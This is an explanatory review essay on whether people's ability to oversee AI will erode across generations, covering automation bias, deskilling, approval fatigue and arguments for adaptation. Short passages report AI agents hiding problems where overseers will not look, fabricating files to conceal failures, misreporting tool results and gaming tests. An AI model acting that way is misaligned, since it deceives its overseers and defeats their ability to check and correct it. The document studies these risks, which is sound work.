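# Will human capacity to oversee advanced AI erode across generations?

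## What overseeing AI requires and how the ability can be lost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, evaluate its output, and correct or stop it when necessary, with the authority to do so. Regulators and AI developers rely on it to catch errors that testing before release misses. In the European Union it is becoming a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the duty applies to most AI in medical devices from August 2028, after a postponement that the EU adopted in July 2026.

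A rule of this kind works only if there are evaluators, people competent to judge whether an AI system's output or action in some field is right. There are two worries about the future supply of evaluators. One is that general ability is falling in the population, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The other is that particular skills fade, or never form, because machines do the work. Evidence for either claim has little bearing on the other.

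### What the overseer does

A patient arrives at an emergency department with a head injury and has a CT scan, a set of X-ray images that show the brain in slices. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist looks at the images and the tool's marks, decides whether the tool is right, and signs a report on which the patient's treatment depends.

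*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this one to show that oversight usually involves several people. The radiologist, who both uses the tool and oversees it, checks one scan at a time. A senior radiologist audits decisions afterwards, and a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. All of them monitor, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. The radiologist may intervene by rewriting a report, while someone at a higher level may suspend the tool for a whole group of patients.

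Suppose the tool misses a small bleed. To catch the error, the radiologist needs enough knowledge of the field to tell a fresh bleed from things that resemble one. They also need the attention to search the right part of the image even though the tool has marked nothing there. They need information about what the system did: the images, the tool's score, and some idea of the kinds of scan on which it tends to fail. Finally, they need the authority to change the report, because seeing the bleed does not protect the patient if they cannot act on it.

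Oversight has failed because people lacked attention, information or the authority to intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, includes a case of each. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had little information about an automatic system that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two of the aircraft crashed. In Polish employment offices between 2014 and 2019, advisers could in principle override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

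Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the requirements for oversight slightly differently. Their condition of "epistemic access" covers both information and the knowledge needed to understand it, and they add "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to do the job properly. The addition is fair, because staff of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had the power to stop a wrong notice, but their performance targets rewarded volume. Like authority, such intentions depend largely on how an organisation treats its staff, and an organisation can change both fairly quickly.

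Knowledge of the field takes longer to restore than the other requirements. A manager can restore authority with a new rule, and a developer can put more information on a screen within months, but a radiologist needs a decade or more of education and supervised practice. A profession that stopped producing competent radiologists would notice late and recover slowly. Whether oversight will erode across generations is therefore mainly a question about knowledge. The other three requirements matter to it chiefly because their failures are easy to mistake for a loss of knowledge.

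Knowledge also gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers gave the correct "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to establish how much protection experience gives. In a mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions also misled very experienced readers, though less than novices.

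### When inattention looks like lost skill

Suppose an audit finds that a hospital's radiologists miss more bleeds than they did before the AI tool arrived. They may have forgotten what a subtle bleed looks like, or they may still know but search less carefully because the tool is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues point out that it can be rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is reliable. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes two forms of automation bias: omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement. Errors of omission in particular look the same in the records as errors caused by ignorance.

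*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a small British experiment, shows how large the effect might be. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with AI six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers with that much experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a cancer in six weeks. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second when they read these cases with AI, which suggests that they searched differently.

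The result calls for caution, partly because the researchers filled the test set with AI errors, 28 in 60 cases, far more than a reader would see in a clinic. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading second. On healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' share of correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%, so they were not simply following the AI. They found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which would also fit a general reluctance to call anything suspicious in the second round.

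Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task once the AI is gone, distinguishes the two explanations. If the radiologists find bleeds at their old rate as soon as the tool is off, the problem was attention or reliance. If they keep missing them, the skill itself has weakened. Taib and colleagues did not run a third round without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the radiologists' performance would recover.

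In practice, attention and knowledge are less distinct than this. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* gives an estimate that radiologists err on a third of abnormal chest examinations, and attributes most of the errors to how they inspect the image and fewer to gaps in medical knowledge. But radiologists learn to search an image well by doing it thousands of times. A radiologist who lets the tool direct the search for an afternoon has a lapse of attention, but one who does so for ten years may no longer be able to search well alone.

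### Five routes to a shortfall

The supply of competent overseers could fall short of the need in five ways, and AI causes only some of them.

General ability could decline from one birth cohort (the people born in the same year or period) to the next. If people born in 2000 reasoned less well on average than people born in 1970, every profession would recruit from a weaker pool, whether or not its members used AI. The effect on radiology would still be uncertain, because medical schools choose from the upper end of the range, which can stay the same even if the average falls.

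Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. In the running example, the radiologist could read a head scan alone in 2020 but no longer can after years of confirming the tool's marks. The word can also mean a reduction in the skill that a task requires, which is the meaning *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives first. This second kind can happen without the first, since a hospital may redesign a job to need less skill while the people doing it keep all the skill they had, at least for a time.

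Never-skilling happens when a newcomer fails to learn a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned it from. A trainee who sees every scan with an AI tool's marks already on it may qualify without ever having found a faint bleed unaided. Clinicians have voiced this fear about electrocardiograms. One clinician interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* described worries about juniors "born into that system" who would lack certain skills. Greengrass adds a related danger, mis-skilling, in which a learner absorbs the machine's mistakes and later reasons from them.

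Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. Researchers can measure a deskilled radiologist's decline against their past record, but trainees who never had the skill have no such record. Researchers must instead compare them with people who learned without the tool, who usually differ in other ways too.

A fourth possibility is that fewer people enter the field, although those who do are as good as ever. Students may avoid radiology because they expect AI to replace radiologists, or hospitals may hire fewer juniors because AI does some of their work. Having fewer people is a problem because good oversight often needs more than one competent person. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with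 exceptions for some police and border uses.

Human skill could also hold steady while the task gets harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how oversight has become harder. Overseers of older systems checked a single prediction or risk score. Systems that generate text or code produce long outputs with no single right answer to compare them against. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, produce plans and intermediate actions faster than a person can review them. Users who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve.

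The radiologist, for example, might go from checking a probability of bleeding to checking a complete draft report, and then to supervising an agent that reads the scan, searches the patient's history and orders further tests. A radiologist who knows as much as a predecessor did ten years earlier could do the first task well and the last badly. That gap would come from the harder task rather than from any decline in radiologists' ability, though better training might narrow it.

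### Telling a generational change from other changes

Claims about generations are easy to get wrong because three kinds of change look alike in the data. An age effect comes with growing older or gaining experience, whatever the year of birth. A cohort effect applies to people born at about the same time and lasts throughout their lives; a particular kind of schooling might produce one. A period effect changes results for people of all ages at a given date, as a new scanner or a pandemic could.

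The effects of age, birth year and test year are hard to separate because a person's birth year equals the year of the test minus their age. Every simple comparison holds one of the three fixed, so the other two change together.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Possible explanations of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds, both tested in 2026 | Period | Age or cohort |
| 30-year-olds tested in 2006 and 30-year-olds tested in 2026 | Age | Cohort or period |
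| The same people tested at 30 and again at 50 | Cohort | Age or period |

If 60-year-olds score 15 points below 30-year-olds in 2026, ability might fall by half a point with each year of age, or it might rise by half a point with each later birth year and not change with age at all. Repeated surveys alone cannot separate steady trends by age, birth year and calendar year. If a model adds some number of points for each year of age and the same number for each later year of birth, then subtracts that number for each calendar year that passes, its predicted scores stay the same. Researchers therefore need an assumption from outside the data, for instance that ability hardly changes between 30 and 40.

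For professional skills, when someone trained often matters more than when they were born. A generational decline in radiology would mean that people who trained with AI are worse at reading scans unaided than people who trained without it were at the same stage of their careers. Researchers can't test this until the people training with AI have finished.

A study that covers only a few months cannot by itself show that a skill is being lost across generations. For example, the Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews compared experienced doctors' unaided detection rates in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. These doctors had trained before the tool arrived, so a fall in their detection rates might be an early sign of deskilling, or a period effect such as a different mix of patients. It could not be a difference between generations, because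 the study included only one. A loss among practising doctors would become generational if each new group suffered it too, or if the doctors who had lost the skill were the ones teaching it.

### Three positions

Researchers and practitioners hold roughly three positions on where this leads. The first is that working with capable AI weakens the ability of the people who are supposed to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues argue this, building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 case that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. The second is that people will adapt, giving up some skills and gaining others. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* presents a medical version of this view. The third is that human skill will not determine whether oversight works, either because other AI systems and institutions will do most of the checking or because AI will become too advanced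 for even the best-trained person to judge.

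## The argument that oversight weakens the people who do it

The idea that automation weakens the people who supervise it dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers of automatic control tended to see human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but could automate only the tasks they knew how to automate. Operators were left with the remaining tasks, and also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. The irony is that taking over requires skills that operators lose when they spend their days watching.

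### Bainbridge's operators

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level of output with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, whereas under inexperienced operators it swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill deteriorates without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators usually take over because something is already wrong with the plant, and one who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

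Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge thought this knowledge was just as easily lost. People recall more readily what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported "some concern" that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

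She gave this argument one sentence and no data, but it matters because it would explain how a loss of competence could stay hidden for decades. If the first people to supervise an automated system learned the work by hand, the system's early safety record partly reflects their training, so it is poor evidence of how safe the system will be after they retire.

Bainbridge distinguished this lasting knowledge from knowledge of what the plant is doing at the moment, which researchers now call situation awareness. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that awareness, however skilled they are.

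Part of Bainbridge's case would hold even if operators never lost any skill, because monitoring is hard even for a fully practised operator. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants also use computers for decisions that computers can make faster, and with more information, than people can. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because a person cannot check those decisions as they happen.

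She did think that operators could preserve their skill through practice, either by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. But she called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

### From plant operators to users of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues updated the argument in August 2026, summarizing it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument concerns people who use AI agents at work, such as developers who let an agent write and run code. These users want to finish their own task, but they must also judge whether each step the agent proposes is correct and safe. To do that properly, they would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives those tools, and its exchanges with other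 software.

Users come to approve an agent's steps without reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also lose situation awareness. Without a clear picture of what the agent has done, they may struggle to fix even simple faults in its code. Over time they lose skill too, because they do less of the searching, doubting and comparing that kept their judgement sharp.

Of these, only the loss of skill could plausibly carry over from one generation of overseers to the next, and much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns fatigue and inattention. In some of it, for example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They might well have found the errors if they had looked.

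Their evidence on skill is mixed in quality. It includes the Polish colonoscopy study, a review of students who relied heavily on chatbots, and brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Their evidence that supervision is tedious comes partly from first-person accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. They also use the phrase "intuition rust", which *Agency Decay and the Risk of AI's Asymptomatic Harms* (2026) applies to the early decline that researchers described among 42 radiation-oncology specialists. The researchers followed the specialists for a year through interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions. These methods are good at showing what specialists notice about their own work, but they do not measure unaided performance.

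Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had expressed the same worry a year earlier. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and described a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, but using it may weaken the coding skills that supervision takes. One senior engineer relied on AI mainly where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by writing software "the hard way". The engineer thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep growing. This engineer is in much the same position as Bainbridge's former manual operators.

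Anthropic's usage records show that hands-on involvement can fall quickly. Between February and August 2025, the average coding session went from 6.2 human turns to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Tasks became more complex over the same months, so easier work does not explain the change. The loss of skill, however, was self-reported by some employees in a survey that was not anonymous, and some of their colleagues were unconcerned.

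### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and inattentive people give poor feedback, whereas a control system in 1983 did not change in response to its operators' behavior.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how an online shop handles refunds, and the agent submits a plan for approval. Early in the day, the developer reads the plan, sees that it would erase old payment records, and rejects it. Dozens of requests later, the developer approves a similar plan because the explanation reads well. The software records the approval but not how carefully the developer read the plan.

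The company behind the agent then counts approvals as successes when it evaluates the agent or trains the next version. Training makes the agent do more of whatever tended to win approval, such as writing confident summaries, interrupting users less often, and simplifying plans so they are easy to skim. Users of the new version have less reason to stop and think, so they scrutinise its work less. Their approvals, which go into the next round of training, become an even poorer guide to whether the work was right.

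This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval a company measures differs from what it wants, which is correct action that somebody has properly checked. AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what the scoring was meant to encourage. Here the weakness in the scoring is that a tired person does it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could hide its problems there. Other researchers have found agents that concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

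Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", which is fair. The studies they cite support some of its links, but none covers the whole loop. In one, users preferred and trusted models that validated them more than other people would. In another, users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. The loop would break if developers checked approvals against some independent measure of quality before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues also mention a shift towards training on feedback from AI systems, which they take as a further sign that human feedback will not correct the problem. But the same shift might weaken the loop, because fewer careless approvals would reach the model.

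Even if the loop is real, much of its effect is on the AI system's output. If training made errors easier to overlook, overseers would miss more of them even with their knowledge intact. The loop would therefore make the job harder as well as adding to any decline in the people doing it.

### The lawyer who only reviews

*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum in July 2026, extends the argument to office work in general. It argues that competence "is not a fixed asset" and that better AI can weaken oversight, because people hand more work to it and get less practice. Gaube and colleagues likewise call it a "central dilemma" that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

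The article's example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The author asks at what point the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. The example is well chosen because a reviewer can see and question a badly worded clause but has nothing to react to when a clause is missing. Someone who has drafted hundreds of contracts is more likely to know what should be there.

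The author offers no data on lawyers, however, and the example could describe two different problems. A lawyer who has drafted documents for twenty years may slowly lose their feel for drafting, which would be deskilling. A graduate who goes straight into reviewing never develops that feel, which is never-skilling. The generational argument depends mainly on never-skilling.

The author also argues that the speed of AI progress makes the matter urgent. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, PhD experts answer about 65% correctly, while the leading AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. These figures are good evidence that AI has overtaken experts on such questions, but not that the experts have got worse. The article's legal point is stronger. EU data protection rules already require that human review of certain automated decisions be meaningful, but guaranteeing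 that someone can intervene does not ensure that they can tell when to do so.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, argues that people in many fields become experts by repeating narrow, well-defined tasks, which organisations are likely to give to AI agents first. Junior staff would then miss the experience they need to develop judgement, and the future workforce would be less prepared to oversee AI. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it either.

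An organisation that saw the problem coming could pay its staff to practise. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use an economic model to explain why it might choose not to. To take a simplified case, suppose an automated checker catches 50 of every 100 errors and a human reviewer catches half of those that remain. The reviewer's skill prevents 25 errors. If a better checker catches 98, the same skill prevents one. Let m be the probability of missing an error while the checker works, K the level of human skill and G the precision of the checker. The mechanism then depends on the condition

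∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

More skill always lowers m, but the condition means that it lowers m by less as the checker improves. Practice costs the same but brings a smaller benefit, so the organisation provides less of it. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, an organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with the least informative one. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects 21.5% and the second 75.0%. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because the organisations start rebuilding skill at once. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of any real workplace. Gan and Gan also note that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and that the mechanism need not apply to them.

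### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Judging an AI system's work in a field takes much of the skill needed to do that work. (Partly empirical)
2. People keep that skill only if they practise it. (Empirical)
3. As AI systems improve, they take over the work that gave people practice, and reviewing the output does not replace it. (Empirical)
4. Newcomers acquire the skill mainly by doing routine work, which AI takes over early. (Empirical)
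5. Employers, schools and regulators will not provide enough other practice to make up the loss. (Empirical, but a forecast)
6. AI systems will continue to need oversight from people with this skill. (A forecast, and partly a judgement about acceptable risk)

Conclusion: as the people who learned by doing the work retire, those who replace them will be less able to oversee AI.

The premises support only a single decline, from people who trained without AI to people who trained with it. The decline would continue through later generations only if something else were also true, such as teachers becoming weaker or AI taking over a larger share of the work each generation. The feedback loop would make the decline worse, but it is not among the premises because the conclusion follows without it.

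Bainbridge's argument supports the first premise less than it may seem to. The operators she described had to take control of the plant themselves, but a reviewer can reject a bad contract without being able to write a good one.

Later research has strengthened the claim that skills fade without practice. Gan and Gan cite Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that skills decay faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones, and Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Both findings are more relevant to AI oversight than Bainbridge's example of adjusting a plant by hand, because overseeing AI is mostly mental work.

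The colonoscopy study is the closest evidence for the third premise. After AI came into routine use, doctors detected fewer growths when working without it, though less effort or a different mix of patients might also explain the fall.

Experiments on learning give mixed support to the premise about newcomers. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI help could affect how well people learned a new programming library, depending on how they used it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than pupils who had practised without AI. Pupils who used a tutoring version, which guided them instead of simply supplying the solution, did not do worse. Newcomers also need to be hired before they can learn on the job. In The Decoder's *Returns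 on intuition*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company now hires more people with long experience than it used to.

Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues, and the World Economic Forum author offer the least support for the fifth premise, that nothing will make up for the lost practice. All of them recommend practice without the automation, which would be pointless if they thought the loss inevitable, so they are warning about what will happen if nobody acts. The experience that Gan and Gan collect from other industries is mixed. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active.

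## The arguments that people adapt, or that human skill will not decide the matter

Some people doubt that working with AI will leave humans less able to oversee it. They expect skills to move to new tasks, as they did with earlier tools, and question whether people who review AI output get too little useful practice. Others accept that human skill may decline but expect AI to surpass human judgment so quickly that the decline will hardly matter.

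### Skills that move

In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah accepts that deskilling happens but argues that most of it is harmless in the long run. Sailors who took up the sextant could no longer read the stars in the detail that earlier sailors had steered by, and satellite navigation later ended sextant skills as well. Individual skill fell each time, but overall performance improved. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff watched pulp mills change to computer control. Operators who had judged the pulp by touch now sat in front of screens, and at one mill they had more time to foresee and prevent problems.

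Appiah sees a similar shift in software. In a 2024 study, people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. If checking is a skill that people practise, reviewing AI output may build the ability that oversight needs. But the study, as Appiah describes it, shows only how the coders spent their time, and people can spend a lot of time checking without being good at it.

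He also argues that critics should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, because that difference is what matters to patients. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, but a separate analysis of 24,000 patients found that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. This comparison is reasonable as long as the tool works. But someone overseeing the tool has to notice when it is wrong, and a good combined result doesn't show that they can, because it could come almost entirely from the tool.

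Evidence on earlier technologies mostly favours Appiah's side. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses of calculator use in classrooms, covering 79 and 54 studies, and both found that calculators improved pupils' skills. Another meta-analysis, with more than 400,000 older adults, linked the use of technology to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, although cognitive decline may also cause people to stop using computers. But habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

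Generative AI may differ from all of these because it composes the argument or the report, whereas a calculator leaves that to the person. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings of essay writers, but the recordings came from 54 people, and other researchers have since published a critique of the analysis.

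Many of the skill losses Appiah considers harmless involve tasks that disappeared, such as understanding Morse code on a telegraph line. Reading a brain scan is different, because people need the skill again whenever the AI tool makes a mistake. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, a blog post that also defends giving up some skills, Belshaw (2026) says that pilots' skill of flying by hand is not obsolete but stays hidden until they need it. How rarely people use a skill is therefore a poor guide to whether they can safely lose it.

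Appiah proposes keeping a reserve of people who have skills of this kind. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared that an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few competent navigators may be enough for a fleet. A reserve suits rare emergencies, but it helps less when thousands of people approve the actions of AI agents every day, unless those people can recognise difficult cases and pass them to someone in the reserve.

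### The mind and its tools

Some philosophers would question whether testing people without a tool measures the right thing. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. The notebook qualifies because it is reliably available and easy to consult, and because Otto trusts it without checking. Otto does worse without the notebook, but it would be odd to conclude that the notebook had damaged him. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, that people who do worse without a tool may be just as able as before and only missing a useful component.

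Unaided performance can be a misleading measure of deskilling. A radiologist who reads scans badly on the first day without an AI tool might need only a week to readjust, and a single test could not distinguish that from a lasting loss of skill.

The idea that a tool can be part of a person's mind works less well as a defence of oversight. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, apply it to language models, but an overseer who trusts a model as Otto trusts his notebook is no longer overseeing it. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a language model fails the original conditions for being part of the mind when people use it well, because they consult it without automatically believing it. *AI as IA* (2025), which considers whether an AI adviser could improve a person's moral reasoning, adds that any defence of this sort depends on a controversial view of the mind.

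*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) is more cautious. It argues that people have always handed memory and calculation to their tools, and have often reorganised and specialised their mental work in response. The danger it sees is "unstructured delegation", where AI also takes over evaluation and nobody works out what people should now do. It calls for explicit boundaries, such as requirements that AI systems justify their answers and signal uncertainty. The degree of delegation also depends on how people use a tool. A radiologist who writes down a reading before looking at an AI tool's marks, for example, delegates less than one who uses the same tool but starts with the marks.

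Tsipursky reports early results that fit this distinction. Besides the mathematics trial, in which the result depended on the chatbot's design, he describes a study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI's help. But if the outcome depends on how people delegate, they can't be relied on to adapt unless someone arranges it. Gutoreva and colleagues are as worried as Mitchell and colleagues about what happens if nobody does.

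### Judging results and authorising actions

Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that AI's effects on thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Their main reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

Someone who searches for flights sees a list, and a bad entry wastes only a moment of their time. If an agent is rearranging their trip and asks permission to cancel a hotel booking, they need to know more to answer well: whether the agent has already booked another room, whether the first one is refundable, and what the agent will do next. They have to follow the plan while the agent carries it out, and a wrong answer may be hard to undo.

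OpenAI assures users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before it does anything of consequence. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from Data & Society, the research institute where one of Mitchell's co-authors works, quotes this assurance and objects that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural, so a request for permission does not by itself give the user control.

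The distinction shows that search engines are a poor precedent for agents, but it doesn't rule out people learning to authorise actions well. Managers who approve payments routinely do this well, but they usually understand the business, and people set the pace of the requests.

Mitchell and colleagues make a better argument, based on the pace of change. People learn how far to trust a tool by seeing where it fails, and this takes time. Agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on users, and some improvements bring new failures. In one study Mitchell and colleagues cite, training models to reason better also made them more likely to make up tools or misreport what a tool had done. A user who had learned the weaknesses of last year's agent might look for the wrong errors in a newer one.

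Better tools for overseers might help people keep up. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend letting users review related actions together. But better interfaces don't help overseers who don't understand the work, and explanations and logs help only people who read them critically. An explanation can also be wrong or make users trust the agent too much. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

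That last problem is the most serious one for the adaptation view, as its defenders acknowledge. Appiah writes that "collaboration presupposes competence" and that people who never had a skill cannot be deskilled. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert, the AI orchestrator, who validates work they may not be able to do themselves, but warn that AI appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs where people have traditionally developed the judgment this role needs. Experienced professionals can become orchestrators by applying their existing skills to a new task, but beginners lack those skills.

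### When AI passes the experts

The argument that human skill will not decide the matter starts with what AI can already do. Leading systems now score far above doctoral-level experts on GPQA's science questions. In 2025, one of Google DeepMind's systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on new problems and within the human time limit. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed long tasks and knowing when one is wrong as human strengths, but noted that several such advantages had shrunk or disappeared while they were writing.

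A decline in human skill might not matter if AI's work becomes too hard for any generation to judge. Suppose, on an invented scale of difficulty, that the best experts of one generation can judge work up to level 100, and those of the next only up to level 95. If AI produces work at level 80, both generations can check it. At level 98 only the older experts can, so the decline matters a great deal. At level 200 neither generation can judge the work unaided, and restoring the lost five points would change nothing. In this example, the loss of skill does harm only while AI's work is in the range just below the limit of the best experts. AI will reach that range at different times in different fields, and in some it has already passed it.

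Experiments partly support the claim that human judgment adds little once AI outperforms people. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Margondai and colleagues review, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) compared with the AI alone. Most of those systems were simple by current standards. But in another trial, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

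Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people often mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore an AI system's advice just when they most need it. He concludes that they should commit in advance to following it, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. This makes sense where someone has already shown that the system is better on the relevant cases, but someone still has to show it. A person bound by such a commitment also could not step in when the system was used in a situation that nobody had tested.

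Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI system that prescribes better treatments than doctors would. Doctors would reject some of its best suggestions as mistakes and might never learn that the suggestions were right. Patients' recovery could eventually settle who was right, and recording who recovered takes much less expertise than predicting it. But somebody has to let the system act first, which is hard to justify when a mistake could kill a patient.

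Some AI systems make decisions too quickly for a person to review each one, however skilled that person is. *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), an opinion article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, cites systems in trading, fraud detection and cybersecurity that make millions of decisions per second. Bainbridge had earlier made much the same point about computers in industrial plants. People could still examine samples of the decisions or set the limits within which the system acts.

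The UK's AI Security Institute judges that existing oversight methods largely work on current AI systems, but only because those systems have features that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning written out as text and a limited ability to game tests. It lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. An AI system that stopped reasoning in readable text would be harder to oversee even if every expert kept their skills.

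### Where human judgment comes back in

If people can no longer judge AI systems' work, safety has to come from somewhere else. One option is alignment, or building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Another is AI-assisted oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. A third is to limit AI capabilities so that people can still check the systems.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take, and laws require human oversight now. They also think a perfectly aligned agent is unrealistic, because an agent flexible enough to serve many people will face conflicting needs. They don't expect training on human ratings to remove the need for oversight either, because careless approvals could feed back into training and produce systems that are harder to oversee.

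*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". People's judgments guide the training of models and the filtering of their training data. The paper also calls the human "the weak link", since outputs are growing longer and more complex and errors of judgment can end up in the trained system. Because oversight depends on human judgment, some researchers want to strengthen it by having AI help people judge.

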